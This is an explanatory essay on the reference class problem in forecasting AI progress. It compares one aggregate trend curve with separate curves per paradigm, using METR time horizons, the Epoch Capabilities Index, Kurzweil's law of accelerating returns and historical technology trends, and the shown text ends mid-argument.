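# One curve or many: choosing the reference class for forecasts of AI progress

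## Why a forecast of AI progress needs a reference class

Most forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence work by extrapolation. A forecaster measures what past systems could do, fits a curve to the measurements and reads off the date when the curve crosses a chosen level. The forecaster first has to choose which past systems to include. Some forecasters fit one curve to the whole record of machine learning. Others split the record by method, because they expect each family of methods to start, speed up and level off on its own schedule. The two approaches can give dates that are years apart, and in some cases splitting the record gives no date.

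Most forecasters who estimate when AI will complete a software job that takes a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours, start from measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a time horizon for each leading model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. By then, recent models had reached roughly a human work week and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies on The Information.

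Forecasters working from the same chart can reach different dates because they disagree about which part of it to use as a guide. Going from 40 hours to 167, the length of a month-long job, takes slightly more than two doublings. A forecaster who uses the recent rate expects the month-long job around July 2027. One who regards the recent rate as a burst, and returns to the seven-month rate of earlier years, expects it in early 2028. When METR extrapolated the long-run trend in 2025, it got 2030, but models released since then have landed above that line, so estimates that start from the present level come out earlier. A forecaster who believes that the latest models owe their gains to one training method, and that it will stop working at tasks of, say, 100 hours, does not expect that method to reach the month-long job at all.

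A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses as a guide to a new one. Forecasters who ask how those cases turned out, and set aside the details of the new one, are taking the outside view, a term that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors made familiar. Forecasters who work from those details are taking the inside view. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the days the plumber and tiler will need, and the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took.

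*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) distinguishes between forecasters who extrapolate past capabilities and those who reason from first principles, such as the computing power of the human brain or the supply of training data. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in 20 years, extrapolated, and arrived at a century or more. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil reasoned from first principles, estimating that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, and arrived at 2029. But to say when machines would reach that speed, he needed Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Moore's law is an extrapolation from past chips to future ones, so his forecast also relied on a reference class.

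Erdil trusts extrapolation for the pace of progress on tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but distrusts it for tasks that AI cannot yet do. One of Erdil's examples shows how forecasters can adopt a reference class without saying so. In an influential 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers would still depend on programmers' ability to write explicit rules for every contingency. That was a fair description of most software at the time, but the class excluded deep learning, in which the system works out its own rules from examples.

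### The reference class problem

The outside view has an old difficulty, which John Venn described in 1866 and which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem of the reference class. Any single case belongs to many classes at once, and the classes have different frequencies. Put formally, a case e belongs to two classes S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the property F is more common in one than in the other:

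Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂)

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses an example from the philosophy of law. At a certain rodeo, 99% of the people present got in without paying, but only 10% of the former Boy Scouts and 33% of the Canadians did. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so nobody can look up a frequency for people exactly like him. The probability that he got in without paying could be put at 99%, 33% or 10%, depending on which group is used as the reference class, and the figures don't determine which to use.

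Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This does not help with Alfred, because neither of his classes, Canadians and Boy Scouts, is a subset of the other. It also involves a trade-off, which Roth and Tolbert illustrate with life insurance. An insurer estimating a client's chance of dying within a year can group the client with people of the same age, weight and medical history. Each added condition makes the group more similar to the client but smaller, and requiring a match in every respect leaves it empty.

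In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the problem affects the main rivals to the frequency definition of probability as well, including versions of the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Some accounts avoid the problem, but in Hájek's judgement they do so by explaining too little about why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. "The chance given that Alfred is a Canadian" and "the chance given that he was a Scout" are then both legitimate quantities with different values. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question of which one to act on.

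Like Alfred, the next leading AI model belongs to several classes at once. It is a machine-learning system, a neural network, a large language model and a reasoning model, and it comes from an industry that has been multiplying its spending. Each class has its own history and rate of growth. Here the narrower classes do sit inside the broader ones, so Reichenbach's advice at least gives them an order. But it does not settle how narrow a class to use, because the narrowest classes are only a couple of years old and contain few models.

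This partly explains why forecasters can argue over reference classes for years without reaching agreement. Roth and Tolbert show how such a disagreement could be settled. Suppose two statistical models predict which hospital patients will need readmission, and for several thousand patients one model gives a 30% chance and the other 10%. Those patients form a reference class. The hospital can wait, count how many come back, and discard or correct whichever model was further off. Whenever two models disagree about many cases, such a check will show that at least one is wrong. A single forecast has no such group to count, so two incompatible estimates can remain equally well justified.

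The first month-long software job is a single event. Forecasters could instead test their reference classes on many smaller predictions, but few records of such predictions exist so far. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They think differing definitions of the target explain some of this disagreement, but by no means all of it.

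### What counts as a paradigm

Forecasters who divide the record of AI progress usually divide it by paradigm, meaning a family of methods with its own way of turning effort (computing power, data, research time) into capability. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists landmarks on the way to current language models.

| Date | Landmark | What was new |
|---|---|---|
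| 1950s | Neural networks | Programs made of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections |
| 1967 | Multilayer perceptron | Several layers of units, each passing its results to the next |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, with large data sets and fast chips to train them |
| 2017 | Transformer | A network design that relates each word of a passage to the others; the basis of large language models |
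| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Reinforcement learning, which rewards success, trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering |

The essay treats the list as an evolutionary tree. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot and a very distant one with everything else that descends from the multilayer perceptron. A tree has no natural level at which to count branches. A cut near the root gives one paradigm, neural networks, which is about 70 years old. A cut at deep learning gives a paradigm that is 16 years old, and a cut at the transformer gives one that is nine. Near the tips, pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning all count separately.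 A still finer cut could separate models that only write answers from agents that run code and check the results.

Whether the aggregate curve and the paradigm curve differ depends on how narrowly a forecaster defines a paradigm. The aggregate curve tracks the best result at each date, whatever method reached it, while the paradigm curve includes only systems built with one method. METR's record begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the two curves are identical for a forecaster who regards the transformer as the paradigm. They differ only if reasoning models, or chatbots, count as a new paradigm.

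Sceptics who say that human-level AI needs a new paradigm may also differ on how big a change they mean. According to the essay, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that deep learning may be enough but large language models are not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else.

The definition above only partly settles how to divide AI progress into separate curves. Pretraining uses text and computing power to improve predictions of text, while reinforcement learning uses graded attempts at problems to raise the rate of success. These look like different ways of converting effort, and they could plausibly stop producing gains at different points. Human feedback is harder to place, as it may mostly have made existing abilities easier to use. No definition removes the overlap between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because developers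 build a reasoning model on top of a pretrained one and its score reflects both.

### Exponential and logistic growth

Whatever the class, the forecaster needs a formula for the curve. The simplest is exponential growth, in which capability C doubles at regular intervals:

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/d)

C₀ is the starting level, t is the time since the start, and d is the doubling time. This exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis rises by equal factors (1, 10, 100), and has no upper limit.

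The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and m is the date of the inflection point, when the curve stops getting steeper. At that date the exponent is zero, so C is half of K. The doubling time starts at about 0.69 divided by r and lengthens from then on.

Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to K · e^(r(t − m)), which is ordinary exponential growth. The logistic curve lies below this exponential by the fraction C/K. The gap is 1% when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point.

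Suppose the time horizon is 5 hours and has been doubling every four months. If its growth is logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours, the curve is now 5% below a pure exponential. If the ceiling is 5,000 hours, it is 0.1% below. The horizon would reach month-long jobs in about 20 months under the higher ceiling and never under the lower one. Telling the two apart today would require measurements accurate to a few per cent. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Data from many models constrain the curve better than data from one, but still leave the ceiling very uncertain. The notes to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* give two reasons for not fitting a logistic trend: with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to wildly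 different ceilings, and METR had seen no sign of slowing.

The shape of the curve also depends on which measure is plotted. A test score in per cent has to flatten near 100, even if the models keep improving as fast as before. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or hitting a wall, requires a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. If that is right, "exponential" describes a trend on a particular measure, and that trend depends partly on how the measure works.

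### Time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to express what AI can do in human terms. The version in use in early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

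To get from passes and fails to a horizon, METR fits a curve for each model. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that the fit has to find. If t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β expresses how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success follows from the same two numbers, as h · (1/4)^(1/β). With a β of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two.

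This is the same logistic formula, but here it is a function of task length and has no bearing on whether growth over time is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates. METR estimates a horizon for each model and then plots it against the date, so the straight line on the chart is an observation rather than an assumption.

Estimates of individual horizons are rather uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but METR found that this fell to nine if the model was treated as having passed every task under 15 minutes. Better results lowered the estimate because the curve no longer had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Long tasks are a particular weakness, since METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours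 or more in early 2026. Growth rates are more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different doubt, about whether equal distances on the axis represent equal increases in difficulty. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Steadily improving models would cross this range quickly, which could look like a burst of progress on the chart.

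METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most month-long work involves other people, so a 167-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over a month of someone's job. For visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with records of AI's performance on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer than those for actual work. Choosing which tasks to measure is therefore also a choice of reference class, and it comes before choosing a curve.

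The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, draws on many benchmarks at once. It uses item-response theory, the statistics behind school tests in which different pupils sit different papers. In the basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply its scores separate weaker models from stronger ones. The fit estimates all three from a large table of results. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap, the method can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

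METR's formula has nearly the same structure, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR, unlike the ECI, ties its scale to something outside the tests. Without that tie, the ECI can combine very different benchmarks, but the result is harder to interpret. The ECI's zero point and unit size are conventions, so it makes no sense to say that a model's ECI has doubled. A rise of the same number of points each year would correspond roughly to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals.

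Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text, without using any tasks. A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any further training. At each step in a text, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one in eight, the loss is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. At one in four, it drops to 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is 8 in the first case and 4 in the second.

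Loss is precise and needs no human timings, but two losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text and in the same units. Loss also has a floor above zero, since no reader can predict every word that someone else will write. Forecasters need other evidence to translate a drop in loss into longer or harder tasks. Most importantly, loss measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can raise a model's time horizon and its ECI while the base model's loss stays the same. A forecaster who uses loss has therefore already chosen a paradigm curve, whereas the other two measures can be used for either kind of curve.

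## The case for one overall curve

Forecasters who fit one curve to the whole record of AI accept that individual methods eventually stop producing gains, but they expect the overall trend to continue for three reasons. First, nobody can list everything that drives progress, so a forecast based on the limits of the known drivers will tend to be too pessimistic. Second, when a method stalls, money and researchers move to existing alternatives. Third, computing power, investment and research effort keep growing, whichever method is ahead.

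### Why lists of drivers fall short

Arguments about whether a curve will keep rising tend to follow the same pattern. Someone attributes the rise to a particular driver, such as smaller transistors or more training text. Sceptics answer that transistors can't shrink forever, or that the internet holds only so much good text, so the curve must be an S-curve. They are often right about that driver. Then another driver that neither side had discussed takes over, and the quantity people cared about keeps rising roughly in line with the naive forecast.

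Defenders of the aggregate curve think this happens too often to be luck. Engineers can easily describe an obstacle they are already running into, but its solution may not exist yet. Forecasters who go through the drivers one by one therefore give the obstacles full weight but miss many of the solutions. The drivers they can name may also depend on something broader, such as the money available to whoever keeps progress going. If one driver fails, that money pays for the search for another. This would explain how people could extrapolate a trend for the wrong reasons and still forecast it correctly.

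Training data is a recent case. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, researchers have repeatedly found new ways to generate data when a shortage threatened to stop progress, but forecasters don't know how long they can keep doing so.

The argument doesn't apply to every rising curve. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and nobody expects a baby to keep growing at its early rate, which would bring it to trillions of pounds by age ten. People understand those processes well enough to know that no new driver of growth will appear.

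Lists of obstacles are incomplete too. The cost of hard-disk storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories in October 2011. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* reports that prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. An engineer's list of the limits of hard disks would have missed the floods. Not knowing what drives a trend should therefore widen the uncertainty in both directions. It is a reason for optimism only if unknown detours outnumber unknown obstacles, and the best reason to think they do is that companies pay people to look for detours.

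### Where the next method starts

The Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms describes how that search might go in AI. While language models still improve with scale, AI companies have little reason to risk money on an unproven alternative. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have "lying around". Once one worked, progress would resume where language models had stopped, at the same rate as before.

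The claim about the level depends on what a new method could reuse. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but the essay attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which the companies have now done. A company that discovered a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Reasoning models fit this picture, since each kept the abilities of the pretrained model it was built on. A method that could not build on a pretrained model could still use the existing chips but would have to learn everything else again, so it might start well below the models it was meant to replace.

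The claim about the rate has less support. Even if computing power keeps growing at the same pace, a new method might need ten times as much of it for each gain, or a tenth as much. The essay does argue that new paradigms should not become rarer. Discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, but fields also attract more researchers, and in practice the two effects roughly cancel. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and the essay expects AI itself to speed up the search. This argument concerns how long the wait for a new paradigm would be, which the essay estimates with Lindy's law, not how fast progress would be afterwards.

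Having many possible replacements for a stalled technology may also help less than it seems. DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, stopped getting much cheaper or denser around 2010. In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021), the blogger Veedrac noted that many replacements were in development and thought it almost certain that one would succeed. In *The pace of progress 4 years later*, Veedrac found that there was little news about most of the new kinds of memory, and admitted to having overestimated the value of "ten prospective solutions to one problem". By then, the most likely way forward was a three-dimensional version of DRAM itself.

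Four years is a short time in chip manufacturing. AI companies can test ideas faster than memory makers can, because a new training method runs on existing chips, while a new kind of memory needs its own production line. A stall of only a few months is therefore more plausible for AI than for hardware, provided one of the waiting proposals works.

### Inputs that keep growing

From 2012, the computing power behind the largest AI projects doubled every 3.5 months, according to an OpenAI analysis that *On AI and Compute* discusses. The projects ranged from AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs, to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero used tens of thousands of times as much computing power as AlexNet. The two systems learned in very different ways, but the growth in computing power continued from one to the other. The world's AI computing capacity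 is doubling every seven months, according to a newer Epoch AI figure in the reading list for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. That figure covers all AI chips rather than the largest projects, so the longer doubling time doesn't show a slowdown.

Part of this growth comes from higher spending, which does not depend on any particular advance in chips. In 2021, Veedrac calculated that $10 billion spent on a single model would buy about 100,000 processors, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. That is 100 times as many as the chipmaker Cerebras had proposed for training a model with 100 trillion parameters. Veedrac later wrote only "Yeah" when looking back at the prediction that funding could grow this much.

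In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel considers fears of stagnating computing power premature because chip designers have other options when transistors stop shrinking. But these inputs may depend on one another more than this argument implies. In an online discussion, Benjamin Todd suggested that if AI spending levelled off, gains in hardware efficiency would fall to almost nothing. Chipmakers need ever larger research budgets to keep improving hardware at the same pace, and those budgets would probably stop growing if total spending on chips did. He thinks progress in algorithms depends on spending in a similar way. If he is right, all the inputs would speed up during an investment boom and slow when it ended, whatever the method.

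### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest version of the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which treats technology as an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies the tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. In his account, any one method follows an S-curve. As it nears its limit, engineers switch to another, and the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

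Kurzweil gives a small mathematical model of this. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, which is exponential growth, and computing power grows with it. Kurzweil then adds that cheaper computing attracts more spending. If N is total expenditure on computing and is itself growing exponentially, the second equation becomes

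dW/dt = c₂NV

Now the percentage rate of growth is c₁c₂N, which rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

To test the idea, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They spanned five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy fitted the formula

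10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth of computing.

Kurzweil also answers the objection that exponential growth uses up its resources, as rabbits in Australia used up the grass. He argues that technology draws mainly on the tools it has already produced and on human ingenuity in changing markets, neither of which runs out as grass does. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but places it a couple of centuries away.

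Researchers disagree about whether computing has kept accelerating. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* replies to recent analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years. It extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 and finds the trend essentially unbroken. If the recent analyses are right, computing is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than Kurzweil's formula gives for any year since about 1960. The law also describes hardware, which is an input to AI. Kurzweil himself thought enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, because someone would still have to work out the software.

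### Trends as a baseline

Veedrac's 2021 essay is more cautious. Over 50 years, the number of transistors manufacturers could fit on a given area of chip rose by a factor of more than 30 million. It stayed close to its trend even though chip designs changed greatly and some essential machines arrived many years late. Around 2000, people in the industry were already joking about predictions that Moore's law would end, and density then rose another 300-fold. Veedrac concludes that the trend should set a "baseline expectation", and that after so many false alarms, a new prediction of its end needs better reasons. Veedrac still expects Moore's law to end eventually, and says it could end soon or suddenly.

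The essay includes trends that ended. In the 1980s and 1990s, transistors became faster as they shrank, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling. That stopped abruptly, and each new generation is now only slightly faster than the last.

When Veedrac returned to the subject four years later, transistor density had fallen below its trend, and the newest manufacturing process in use had raised density by only about 35%. Yet AI chips had improved so much that Veedrac could no longer tell how much density had contributed. Part of the improvement came from designers devoting more of each chip to the arithmetic that neural networks need. This is the pattern that defenders of the aggregate curve describe, in which a known driver weakens and the quantity of interest grows faster anyway.

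### One trend, exponential growth and how much to trust them

People who argue for one overall curve often fail to distinguish three claims: that progress follows a single trend, that this trend is exponential, and that forecasters should rely on it almost entirely. Progress could follow a single trend that isn't exponential, and even if the trend is exponential, forecasters could have good reason to give other evidence substantial weight.

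Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the second claim and, in effect, the first. They used six measures of data storage, transmission and calculation, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting results, whatever the technology, so they were fitting aggregate curves. A plain exponential did not fit any of the six measures, because the doubling times had shrunk.

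Several faster curves fitted about equally well. One was Kurzweil's double exponential. Another reaches infinity at a finite date, so it has to break down before then. A third joined two ordinary exponentials at a trend break, and it scored slightly better than the curve that reaches infinity on five of the six measures, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to choose a winner. They also doubted that the third curve would forecast well, since a trend that has changed once may change again. They could not tell from more than a century of data whether computing had followed one accelerating trend or two steady ones, and METR's record of time horizons covers only seven years.

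A single trend can also hide a lot of variation. The research group AI Impacts summarises work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who found that processing power per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years on average. Growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and later sped up to tenfold every 3.5 years. A forecaster who extrapolated from the slow period would have been too pessimistic, even though the long-run trend held.

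The claim about how much to rely on the trend makes the most difference to a forecast. Few people would deny that a long-running trend deserves some weight, and those who stress unknown drivers often ask for little more than that. Astral Codex Ten goes further and calls extrapolation from current language models the best way to forecast AI progress. At METR's recent rate, AI would complete a month-long software job around July 2027. A forecaster who otherwise expects a long stall would put the chance of meeting that date at about 20% if they gave the extrapolation a weight of 20%, and at about 90% if they gave it a weight of 90%. Most of the evidence that defenders offer supports giving the trend some weight, but it is much weaker support for letting the trend outweigh everything else.

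### Flat stretches and the AI winters

Critics object that a chain of S-curves need not look exponential, because nothing in the idea determines how long the flat stretches last. Suppose capability doubles every d months during a growth period of length g, and then stays flat for a period s before the next method takes over. The average doubling time over the whole cycle is

d · (g + s)/g

If growth lasts three years with a doubling time of four months, adding a flat stretch of six months raises the average doubling time to 4.7 months, which would hardly show on a chart. Adding a flat stretch of ten years instead raises it to more than 17 months.

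Funding and interest in AI collapsed during the AI winters, usually dated 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Defenders of a single curve reply that a loss of enthusiasm is different from a halt in progress, and that the winters are hard to see on a graph of computer chess performance.

Chess strength is measured in Elo ratings, and a beginner rates around 800. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program reached that level in 1957, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating before or since. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. Ratings rose in a roughly straight line, which means the odds of beating a fixed opponent grew roughly exponentially, since every 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by about ten. The one notable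 jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of normal progress and coincided with a change to faster computers.

The chess record answers only part of the objection. The 1957 rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. The Swedish list begins in 1984, so good data cover the second winter but not the first. During the second winter, chess programs had help from outside AI, because the computer industry was selling faster chips every year whether or not anyone was funding AI research. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the top program of 1984 ran on a 4 MHz processor and the top program of 2005 on a 1,200 MHz one.

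*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares an old version of Stockfish, given extra computing power, with a version from years later. It estimates that faster computers explained 30 to 50% of a decade's gains, and better algorithms the rest. This supports the view that growing inputs can keep a field advancing through a slump.

The chess graph is weaker evidence about handovers between paradigms. For most of this period the leading chess programs all worked by searching through possible sequences of moves, so the graph mainly shows one method improving. A stall in language models would test whether a new method could take over quickly. The argument that one would assumes that companies still have money to try alternatives, but a stall could itself drive investors away, as disappointment did in the AI winters.

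### Which trends count as evidence

Defenders say that "the curve will continue" has been a good forecast. Critics ask which past trends they mean, and how well the forecast has done across all of them. This is the reference class problem again, applied to trends. Someone in 2009 who expected Spain's economy to continue on its earlier path would probably have been badly wrong about the next ten years.

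World population can look like either a success or a failure for exponential extrapolation. Some defenders of a single curve cite it because people have so often been wrong to predict an end to its exponential growth. But its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, and since then the world has added roughly a billion people every 12 years, which is close to a straight line. No exponential can continue forever. A population of 1,000 growing at 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. Defenders can accept this, because they claim only that the trend will last through the range that matters. But they need a reason other than past growth to think the limit lies beyond that range.

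Moore's law, the favourite example, may be unrepresentative too. Kurzweil reports that Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, suggested it was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chipmakers who knew the expected trend could plan and invest to stay on it, whereas nobody was doing that for Spain's economy.

People also tend to forget the trends that broke. Rieber collects several from computing, the field with the best-known successes. For about 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of DRAM chips every three years. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. The clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book still showed it rising, because he had used an industry projection from 2002.

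When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and computations per dollar kept growing exponentially. Defenders of one overall curve can reply that clock speed was never what mattered, but only if they had chosen computations per dollar beforehand. In 2003, both measures had long exponential records, and a programmer whose software could use only one processor at a time had good reason to care about clock speed.

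## The case for a separate curve for each paradigm

Forecasters who give each paradigm its own curve argue that a trend is only as reliable as the process that produces it. Each paradigm turns particular inputs into capability, and someone who studies those inputs can estimate how much further it will go. These forecasters give less weight to the length of the overall record, because they think a few timely inventions kept progress going. Some also believe that language models will never acquire certain abilities, however large they become.

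### Inputs that run out

Once a company has pretrained on most of the good text that people have written, it has to reuse that text or generate more, and a model may learn less from either than from new writing. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) takes the billions of dollars that companies spend on pretraining data each year as a sign of how heavily their models depend on it.

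Reinforcement learning needs problems that a computer can grade. Maths supplies plenty, since the Lean software can verify every step of a proof. Nobody has comparable software for negotiating a contract or judging a business plan. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond subjects where checking is easy. Ruthenis allowed that workarounds, such as having another AI do the grading, might bring a one-off gain but no more.

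A new method can also grow for a while by taking computing power from older ones. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, and that this amount grows tenfold each year while the company's total training compute grows fourfold. Its share then rises 2.5-fold a year and reaches 98% after five years. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, progress from this method slows by 40%. A straight line fitted to the first five years would miss the slowdown, but a forecaster who knew the company's compute budget could have calculated when it would happen.

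Some of these limits are firmer than others. A share of compute cannot exceed 100%, but researchers have repeatedly found ways round shortages of text. The supply of gradable problems is harder to judge, because AI might write new problems and the programs that grade them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, expects recent methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, a method that works only on gradable problems could still help to develop the method that replaces it.

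Two methods can improve at different rates even with the same input. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. In that paper, transformers and LSTMs, an older network design for text, have different perplexity curves. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to differ from language models far more than transformers differ from LSTMs, so he considers the scaling curves of language models irrelevant to it.

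### How few inventions the trend rests on

Since the start of METR's record, developers have added two major training methods to pretraining: human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning. If progress would have slowed without them, the straight line on METR's chart depends on developers having introduced both methods in time.

Two successes don't establish a law. Suppose a forecaster starts with no idea how often new methods arrive in time, and regards every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n timely arrivals and no late ones, the probability that the next k will all be timely is

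(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

When n is 2, this gives a probability of 75% for the next invention and 50% for the next three. Measuring more models between inventions makes the line look more reliable but doesn't change these probabilities.

The calculation leaves out what people know about how the inventions came about. In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant recalls the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence that the leading companies could innovate when existing methods hit diminishing returns. A forecaster who thinks the companies were deliberately looking for a new method, and had several candidates, can reasonably go above 75%.

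### Abilities a method may never acquire

A method might lack an ability that more text or computing power would not supply. Byrnes believes language models lack continual learning in this way. He uses the term to mean the ability to keep acquiring new concepts and building on them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the model can take in new information only through its context window, the text it can process at once.

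Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Someone trains a language model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then puts linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

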